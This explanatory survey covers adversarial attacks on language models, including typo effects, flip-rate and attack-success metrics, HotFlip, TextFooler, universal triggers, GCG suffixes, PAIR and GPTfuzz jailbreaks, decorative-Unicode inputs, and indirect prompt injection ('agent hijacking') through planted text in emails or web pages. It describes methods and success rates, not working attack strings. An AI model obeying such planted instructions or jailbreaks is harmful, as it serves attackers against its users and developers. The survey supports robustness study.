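# Adversarial attacks on large language models, their weak robustness to small input changes, and whether tool-assisted agents are more resilient

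## What counts as a small change, an attack and a robust answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Its robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct or harmless when its input text changes. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail. Adversarial attacks on other systems predate large language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a systematic way to compute inputs that fool neural networks.

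Language models have made the problem more pressing because many of them now search the web, run code and send email as well as answer questions. Some researchers think the weakness is built into the way these models work, while others think better training and longer reasoning remove it. Researchers also disagree about whether tools help. A calculator or a search engine might give a model something more reliable than its own reading of the prompt, but it might also give an attacker more places to put text. The published results do not settle this by themselves. Vassilev and colleagues remark that results in this field are routinely incomparable because papers do not share assumptions and methods.

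### From prompt to answer

A model's prompt is all the text it receives before it answers. Besides the user's question, this usually includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents that the surrounding software has added. A program called a tokenizer splits this text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed list. The model represents each token as a long row of numbers and passes these rows through a stack of layers, where each position can use information from the tokens before it. The output is a probability for every token on the list. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt should give the same answer. More often it picks at random according to the probabilities,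 so two runs on an identical prompt can differ.

Typos can do damage because the model receives text as tokens rather than letters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. A stray letter turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which has much to do with youth. Leading spaces, capital letters and line breaks also change the tokens, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, 2026). Tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more fragile than those that use smaller pieces, according to *TokSuite* (2025), because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments.

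Models can often correct for typos. Tsuji and colleagues gave several open models dictionary definitions and asked for the matching word, using only definitions that each model had answered correctly in clean form. With one stray character added, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 2 family still found 86% of the words and the largest found 95%. The team then switched off the 0.5% of the smallest model's neurons that responded most strongly to typos. Its accuracy fell to 73% on the misspelled definitions, but also from 100% to 84% on the clean ones. Correcting typos therefore seems to be part of how the model processes text in general, rather than a separate mechanism.

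### When a change is small

For images, a typical rule counts an attacker's change as small if it shifts no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that text has no agreed equivalent. Counting altered characters does not work well, because deleting "not" removes only three letters but can reverse a question, while a complete rewording may replace nearly every token without changing the correct answer.

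Work on language therefore tends to judge changes by meaning. A change is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. This criterion works for exam questions with an answer key, but not for attacks that aim at forbidden output, where any text may serve the purpose. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always leave the attacker's choice of text unbounded.

"Robust" is used loosely too. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), formally defines a model as robust to the extent that its output f(x) stays "stable or correct" when a perturbation δ alters the input x. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is stable without being correct. Similarly, a model that refuses every request never does harm but is useless. Anyone who claims that a system is resilient should therefore specify whether it keeps the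 right answer or avoids harm, since a defence can achieve one without the other.

### Accidents, searches and planted instructions

Most changes to prompts are accidental. People mistype, paraphrase, reorder the options of a multiple-choice question, or paste in a page of irrelevant material. Because nobody chose these changes for their effect, the natural question is how often they affect the answer.

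An attacker who searches tries many variants of an input and keeps one that makes the model fail. The same misspelling can come from careless typing or from a long search, and it is adversarial only if someone chose it for that effect. Some experiments fall in between. Tsuji and colleagues inserted random characters, but placed them in the words that mattered most to the answer, which they identified from a model's internals. Their 86% is therefore probably pessimistic for ordinary careless typing.

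To plant instructions, an attacker writes a command into a web page, an email or a file that a model may later read on someone's behalf. The text can be short, clear and correctly spelled. The model interprets the command correctly but follows it even though the attacker has no authority to give it, so a model that repaired every typo could still fail in this way. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel.

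### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's internal weights, and can calculate how a given change would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and see the responses. Vassilev and colleagues also describe gray-box cases, for instance an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Attacks can transfer between models, which blurs the boundary between these categories. An input found with white-box access to a freely downloadable model sometimes works on a closed one as well. Attacks can also be static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning the attacker revises them in response to the defence.

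An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their control over the prompt. An attacker with query access can prompt the model directly, while one with what NIST calls resource control can only edit material that the model may later read.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Typically the user is the attacker, and the developer's restrictions are the target. Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. It is indirect when the text sits in material that the model reads for a user. The attacker is then a third party, and the user is often the victim. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The categories overlap, since planted text can itself contain a jailbreak, but a low jailbreak rate is weak evidence that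 a model will ignore commands in an email.

### The agent loop

A tool is an outside program that a model can call, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a mail client. A tool-assisted agent is a language model that calls such programs in a loop. Suppose a user asks whether Friday's train booking is confirmed.

1. Read. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools.
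2. Decide. It writes either a final answer or a request for a tool, here a mailbox search for the booking.
3. Call a tool. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the search.
4. Read the result. The software adds the emails it found to the prompt, and the loop returns to the second step.

Even a completely reliable tool may not help if the model misreads the request, because the model will send the wrong query and the tool will accurately answer that query. The fourth step also brings in text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls attacks that use such text "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in which the user gives the agent a legitimate task and the data contains a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

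### Accuracy and flips

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and someone then rewords every question. Thirty right answers become wrong and 25 wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points, from 80.0% to 79.5%. But 55 answers have switched between right and wrong, a flip rate of 5.5%, which is eleven times the fall in accuracy. Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers flip, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones cancel out.

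Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed measuring the percentage of answers that flip between right and wrong when a model is compressed, meaning reduced so that it needs less computing power. The calculation is the same whether the model or the prompt changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those some answers had still flipped. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The paper acknowledges that an exact tie can easily be luck with so few questions, but about a third of the answers had still flipped.

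Flips need their own baseline because a model may change its answer even when the prompt is unchanged, since software usually draws tokens at random. If a model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs will disagree about correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), or 18% if p is 90%. A study that runs each version of a prompt once and counts the differences will attribute some of this noise to the rewording.

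Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, deal with this by asking each question many times. They estimate the probability of a correct answer with and without irrelevant text before the question. Their instability measure is the average size of the change in that probability, whether up or down. If one question goes from 90% to 50% and another from 50% to 90%, average accuracy is unchanged but instability is 40 percentage points. Another measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. They resample the answers to the unaltered prompts to estimate how much apparent change chance alone would produce, and subtract it.

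### One try and many tries

The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, which has at least two meanings. It can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. The second is common in work on jailbreaks, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026).

An attack's success rate on a single try can be much lower than its success rate over many tries. If an attack works 1% of the time, 100 independent tries all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K for K independent tries with success probability p. Two papers may therefore report 1% and 63% for the same attack, depending on which rate they use.

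Real attacks can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better, but if requests differ in difficulty, the average success rate will rise more slowly. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on half of all requests and never works on the other half. The average for one try is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded on only about 43% of requests. In a CAISI agent test with five malicious tasks, average success rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 tries would have brought success to almost 100%, so some of the tasks must have been much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses findings of similarly slow growth on larger collections of mathematics problems and jailbreaks, where the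 negative logarithm of the average success rate falls only as a power of the number of tries.

The number of attempts also matters. In one public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. With that many attempts, a success rate of one in a thousand would still mean more than 250 successful hijackings.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how success was judged and how many tries were made. Nguyen and colleagues used three automatic judges to assess eight jailbreak methods. One method, which translates requests into less widely used languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% under a judge that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. When the team reviewed 50 of the replies from one model, they found that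 31 translated the request instead of answering it.

### Why an average says little about the worst case

Vassilev and colleagues equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. The difference is easy to underestimate. There are about 12.4 million ways to mistype two letters in a 200-letter question. If a model fails on only 100 of these variants, it is right on more than 99.999% of them, and a researcher who tests 1,000 at random has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker needs to find only one of the 100 and doesn't have to search at random.

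Worst-tail degradation focuses on the questions where performance drops most, but for each question it still averages over irrelevant texts that nobody chose for their effect, so it doesn't show how well a model would withstand an attacker. Conversely, a model that a determined attacker can always break may be quite dependable for people who just make typing mistakes.

The same limit applies to large numbers of failed attacks. Willison (2026), discussing 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, accepted that training seems to make such attacks much harder, but saw no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. If the 6,000 attempts had been independent draws from a single pool of attacks, their failure would put that pool's success rate below roughly 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but it would put no limit on the success rate of attacks from outside the pool.

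## How the published attacks work

Most published attacks on language models adapt a method that researchers first used on image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. The attacker searches all the changes they could make for the one that does most to push the model towards a wrong answer.

### The discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label. If x is the list of pixel values, r the change and l the wrong label, the problem is to

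minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change and f(x + r) is the network's label for the altered picture. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so they used an approximation. It worked for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled everything an ostrich, although people could hardly see any difference from the originals.

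Random changes did much less damage than computed ones. On pictures of handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while computed changes about one sixteenth as large brought it to zero. Changes computed for one small network also transferred to a second network of similar design, causing errors on 20.3% of digits, while somewhat stronger random noise caused none.

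Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation for why tiny changes can fool an image classifier. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, raises it by ε × m × n. Because images have many pixels, the total increase can be large even though each pixel barely changes. Random noise has little effect because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

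Neural networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly when the input changes only slightly. They tested this by calculating the gradient, which is the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel, and changing every pixel by one step in the direction that increases the error. One network then misclassified 89.4% of the pictures of digits, though people could still read them easily. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a theoretical study of this weakness in convolutional networks, a common type of image network.

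### Why text is harder to attack

An attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. With white-box access, they could calculate how to nudge the row of numbers that represents a token, but the result would almost never match a real token, so nobody could type it. The attacker has to replace one token with another, and the gradient at the original token doesn't reliably predict the effect of the replacement. Trying every combination is rarely possible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion ways to fill just three positions.

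Despite these obstacles, most attacks on text fit one general objective:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ in A(x).

Here x is the original text, y is the correct answer, and A(x) is the set of altered texts that the attacker may use. L is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The families of attack differ mainly in which alterations they allow and how they search among them. Attacks on refusals have no correct answer to move the model away from, so the attacker maximises some measure of how fully the model complies.

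Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative, and gives "positive" a probability of 90% for the review "A warm, funny film". The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 0.11. If swapping one word lowers the probability to 40%, the loss rises to 0.92 and the label becomes negative. An attacker who may replace one word with a near-synonym would look for the replacement that gives the highest loss.

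### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to each text and left the rest unchanged, because software at the time could not reliably paraphrase a text without changing its meaning. The texts came from SQuAD, which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. A program wrote sentences that resembled the question but concerned a different name, number or thing. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the correct answer. For each question, the attack tried up to five sentences on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer, which requires only black-box access.

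The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Much of the drop occurred even without searching, since the average fell to about 47% when Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, without consulting the model. People scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs and 89.2% with a random extra sentence.

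These failures are in a sense the opposite of those in image classifiers, which react to changes that make no difference. The reading systems missed a difference that mattered, taking a sentence about something else for the answer because it shared words with the question. When the attack turned a right answer wrong in the four systems examined most closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

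In a second version of the attack, Jia and Liang searched over arbitrary sequences of words, which no longer had to be grammatical. The search needed more access to the model because it used the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The average score of the four systems fell to 6.7%. The gibberish transferred less well between systems than the grammatical sentences did, which suggests that it exploited quirks of individual systems.

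Retraining helped less than it first appeared to. One system that scored 34.8% under attack reached 70.4% after training on similar distracting sentences. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, and the retrained system scored 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. The systems of 2017 are obsolete, but Zhang, Koyejo and Yang ran much the same test on newer models in 2026 when they measured the effect of irrelevant text.

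### Ranking swaps by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text even though tokens cannot move gradually. A classifier can represent each position in a text as a list of zeros with a single 1, which marks the character or word that is there. Replacing a with b changes the 1 at a to 0 and the 0 at b to 1. The first-order estimate of the effect is therefore a difference between two slopes:

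estimated change in loss = ∂L/∂x(b) − ∂L/∂x(a),

where x(a) and x(b) are the entries for a and b at that position. The advantage is speed. One run of the model and one backward calculation give the slopes for every possible replacement at every position. Testing every single-word swap in a 200-word review with a 10,000-word vocabulary would otherwise take about two million runs.

In the invented film review, suppose the attacker considers three replacements for "funny":

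| Word | Slope | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny (original) | −0.9 | – | – | 90% |
| witty | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 92% |
| amusing | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.30 | 67% |
| comic | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.81 | 40% |

The estimates are too large because they assume the slope stays constant from the original word to its replacement. They still rank the words correctly here, so the attacker can try "comic" first and run the model once to check. The ranking can be wrong in other cases. For changes at several positions, HotFlip explores several promising sequences of changes in parallel.

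The method requires white-box access, since the slopes come from the model's weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it mainly on a character-level classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of articles. In a separate test with crowdworkers, median human accuracy was 87.5% on clean articles and 85.7% on altered ones, so the changes rarely kept people from recognizing the topic. Training the classifier on HotFlip's character swaps lowered the attack success rate to 69.3%, compared with 95.6% after training on randomly chosen swaps.

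The team also attacked a film-review classifier by replacing whole words, which was much harder. They allowed only one or two replacements, each close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech. The attack worked on just 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had originally got right. The 98.2% therefore applies to a classifier that read single characters and an attacker free to misspell words. HotFlip's estimate outlasted the attack itself, and later searches for trigger phrases and for suffixes against chat models rank their candidates in the same way.

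### Synonym swaps without the model's weights

An attacker who cannot see the weights can measure the importance of a word by deleting it. If removing "warm" from the invented review lowers the probability of "positive" from 90% to 82%, and removing "funny" lowers it to 55%, then "funny" is the better target. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack based on this idea. It goes through the words in order of importance and tries near-synonyms for each. It keeps replacements that fit the grammar and that an automatic measure rates as close to the original sentence in meaning, and it stops when the label changes. The attacker needs only black-box access, but the model must return probabilities as well as labels.

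One of the targets was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its accuracy on a set of long film reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, although TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words on average. Each attack took about 1,100 queries. The accuracy of an older type of network fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

The large gap between this result and HotFlip's 2% is partly because TextFooler could change as many words as it needed and accepted looser synonyms. Human checks suggest that most of its changes left the correct label intact. People gave altered short film reviews the same label as the originals in 92% of cases. Agreement was 85% on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of a text whose meaning had changed.

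Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with replacing words at random positions. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while replacing the same share of words at random positions cut it to 68.3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the choice of which words to replace. The altered texts were also fairly specific to the model they targeted. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the long reviews that had fooled the older network.

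### One phrase for many inputs

The attacks described so far need a new search for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short phrase that would cause the same error on almost any text. Their objective averages over a whole collection of inputs:

minimise the average of L(a + x, t) over texts x,

where a is the phrase, a + x is the text with the phrase in front, and t is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The loss now measures distance from the wrong answer, so the attacker makes it small.

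Averaging the loss across inputs favours phrases that work on many inputs over phrases that work very well on only one. Suppose one phrase moves the probability of "negative" to 98% on one positive film review but only to 10% on two others, giving an average loss of 1.54. A second phrase moves it to 60%, 55% and 60% on the same reviews, giving an average loss of 0.54. The search selects the second phrase, which changes all three labels.

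An attacker needs white-box access to find a phrase, because the search ranks candidate words with a version of HotFlip's estimate, but anyone can then copy the phrase and use it without such access. Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious sentiment and still found three that cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, single words found using two models reduced a third model's accuracy on one class of questions from 90.9% to below 1% on average.

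Wallace and colleagues traced part of the effect to known biases in the training data, where some words occur so often with one label that a model can do well by relying on them. Models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, which explains why the phrases transferred. The researchers also found a phrase that made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text whatever the user wrote. The same phrase worked on a larger version of GPT-2.

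The original phrases were mostly odd strings of words that a person or a filter could spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a search for more natural-sounding phrases. Phrases found using one film-review model lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%.

### Suffixes against chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, which gave attackers a new target. People had found many jailbreaks by hand, but automatic searches had mostly failed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined ideas from the earlier attacks into an automatic search that worked. They left the forbidden request unchanged and added a suffix, usually meaningless to a reader. They used gradients to guide the search towards a suffix that made the model more likely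 to accept the request. As with trigger phrases, they searched for one suffix that would work across many requests, using several open models at once.

With white-box access to Vicuna, a small open chat model, the attack obtained harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests. Suffixes found on open models also worked on models that the team could query only as black boxes, with success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2. The rate on Anthropic's Claude was 2.1%. Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes transferred so well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make it an unusually good stand-in.

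Later work found transfer much less dependable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. For three models, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, adding a suffix produced no average increase in harmful answers. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between two sizes of Llama 2. The resistant models had all had preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate examples of good answers refused ordinary harmful requests, but suffixes easily made them comply.

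Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They gave results on closed models less weight because a developer may block known suffixes without announcing it. They stressed that they had shown only that the published search does not reliably find transferable suffixes, which may still exist.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested direct white-box attacks on three open models of different sizes, with OpenAI's GPT-4o judging whether the answers were harmful. The attack success rate was 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 39.9% on one with 1 billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. Forbidden requests for computer code succeeded more often, at 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3% on the same three models. As in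 Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of judges, a check for refusal phrases gave much higher figures, for instance 93.3% instead of 62.6% on the smallest model.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack in this way. Their evidence is weak for such a general claim, because the three models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size. They also kept the search short to save computing power, so a longer search might raise the 4.0% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B. Even so, the drop from 99% on Vicuna is large, and it fits Meade and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training make a model much harder to break with a suffix.

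### Searches run by a second language model

Gradient-guided searches are slow and mostly produce nonsense. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) uses another language model to do the search instead. In its method, PAIR, an attacking model writes a version of a forbidden request and sends it to the target, and a judge decides whether the reply complies. If it doesn't, the attacking model receives the result and revises its attempt. PAIR has the same aim as suffix attacks, but its prompts are in ordinary, readable language, and the attacker needs only to send prompts and read replies.

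With at most 90 queries for each of 100 forbidden requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% of the requests against Vicuna, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on between 0% and 4% against Llama 2 and two versions of Claude. A request counted as a success if at least one attempt worked. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, while the gradient-guided search on open models was allowed about 256,000 per request.

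Readable jailbreaks also transferred somewhat better. Of those found on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of the suffixes found on Vicuna. Almost none worked on Claude or Llama 2.

The judge adds uncertainty to all these numbers. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with three human experts and chose one that misclassified only 7% of harmless replies as harmful but missed 47% of the replies the experts considered successful jailbreaks. Missed successes would make the attack look weaker than it was. But the search stops at the first reply the judge accepts, so up to 90 attempts per request give the judge many chances to misclassify a harmless reply as a success.

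### Random variation and stylised characters

An attacker can also make random changes, try the results and keep whatever works. Jia and Liang's search over gibberish partly worked this way. GPTfuzz, a later method for getting past refusals, starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, alters them at random and uses language models to help assess the results. Like PAIR, it needs only black-box access. It relies on making many attempts and needs little insight into why any of them failed.

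Some changes require no search. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every text character, includes decorative versions of ordinary letters that people use on social media. A reader sees the same word, but the tokenizer receives different characters and may produce entirely different tokens. In *TinyAttack*, Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu (2026) rewrote test inputs in five such styles. Performance fell by 29% to 92% on open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and by 6% to 88.5% on closed models from the Gemini and GPT families.

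These ranges cover many combinations of model and task, so they show the extremes rather than a typical loss. The largest losses are still striking, since the attack doesn't change the wording. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and someone who likes decorative lettering could cause the same failure by accident. This weakness may be one of the easier ones to fix from outside the model, since software can convert many decorative letters to plain ones before the model reads them.

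### Old attacks on newer models

Developers often replace a model within months, so a published attack may target a model that is no longer in use. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Its classification tests reuse instructions and questions that earlier attacks had altered with the help of other, mostly older models. The altered texts stay the same for every version, so these tests show whether old adversarial inputs still work. The OpenAI models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results cover updates from that period and provide little evidence about the newest models.

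Newer versions were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 87.4% with clean instructions and 55.6% with altered ones. Another fell from 74.2% to 43.0%. The version released between them, from November 2023, scored only 18.9% with clean instructions and 3.8% with altered ones. Liu and colleagues found that its outputs often did not use the required answer format. Much of its apparent weakness was therefore a failure to follow instructions, whether clean or altered.

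On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with a few worked examples in the prompt, four versions of GPT-4 scored 87.1%, 83.7%, 85.9% and, for the newest, 68.5% on clean prompts. When an old attack altered the instructions, they scored 87.7%, 82.7%, 85.0% and 65.2%. The attack lowered scores by at most about three percentage points, and one version's score did not fall at all. The newest version, however, scored at least 15 points below the others even on clean prompts. Someone who looked only at the scores under attack would conclude that it was much less resistant, when most of the difference was there without an attack.

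Liu and colleagues also ran PAIR, GPTfuzz and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of attack at once. These methods adapt to the target's replies, so they produce new inputs for each version. Against these attacks, the newest of three GPT-4o versions refused more often than its predecessors. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which was the worst at classification, resisted jailbreaks better than the others in its family. Liu and colleagues suspect that added safety measures harmed its other abilities, but they could not check because the model is closed.

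The Llama results were less encouraging. Among the largest models, the original Llama resisted GPTfuzz better than its successors, while a Llama 3 model best resisted PAIR and TAP. Within the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, larger models refused less often under attack than smaller ones. This goes against the pattern Tan and colleagues reported for suffix attacks, and the comparison is cleaner because all the models come from one developer.

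## The view that the weakness is built into language models

The attacks described so far worked on systems as different as news classifiers and general chat models, and newer versions of these systems did not reliably stop them. Some researchers conclude that the weakness comes from the way language models work, and that training can therefore reduce it but never remove it. Their four arguments are that models may rely on surface patterns, that models receive commands and data as a single text, that researchers have struggled for a decade with an easier version of the problem, and that some theorems appear to rule out complete protection.

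### Surface patterns in school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the first of these arguments with GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers and conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as being a whole number. They filled each template 50 times to produce 5,000 new problems that need the same steps as the originals. They then tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples before it reasoned step by step.

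A further version adds a clause that looks relevant but has no bearing on the answer. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
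|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem had a modest effect on most models, and changing only the names mattered less than changing the numbers. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy. The often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and applies to the worst-affected models, such as Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem that lacked the clause mostly didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

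Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models reproduce solution steps from similar problems in their training data instead of reasoning formally. For instance, they noticed that models tended to multiply when a problem contained the word "discount", whatever the context. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model that has learned to use every number will usually be right.

### The dispute over the evidence

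Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object that 100 original problems are too few to support most of the claims about names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B solved 87 of them. If its answers are independent, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, and its score on the new problems is just inside that range. When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. The results for all the models together gave weak evidence of a real decline.

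The new problems may also be harder. In the original paper's example template, the total is 62 toys in the original problem but ranges from 100 to 500 in the new ones. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that on this template the larger numbers alone would lower the score of one model, Phi-3.5-mini, by 4.5 percentage points through addition mistakes. Its overall drop was 5.9 points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later confirmed in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the new problems contain larger numbers on the whole. They retested 20 open models with a method that allows for differences in problem difficulty. The performance of eight models changed significantly, and for four of them the size of the numbers accounted for the change.

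Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results on names and numbers are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the people in it are called, rather than with a certain probability, so every answer that switches between right and wrong when a name changes counts against the model. This is a fair point, since average scores can hide these switches, but the team never checked whether schoolchildren meet the same standard. The effect also seems small in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points in a test reported in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026).

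The effect of adding an irrelevant clause is harder to dismiss. Ivanova and colleagues found that it made all 25 models significantly worse, and Długosz and colleagues did not examine it. But the clauses may not all have been irrelevant. The original team never released these problems, so others have had to write their own. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Opus wrote 945 usable clauses. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant, and on those the drop was at most two points, which could be chance. One rejected clause mentioned a later review that had reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which a sensible reader might well take into account.

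On this interpretation, the models reasonably assume that nobody would mention the small kiwis unless they mattered. However, the filter may have made the test too easy. A clause that GPT-5.5 classifies as ambiguous probably misleads other models too, so the filter may have removed the hardest fair cases along with the unfair ones. When a second, less strict model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

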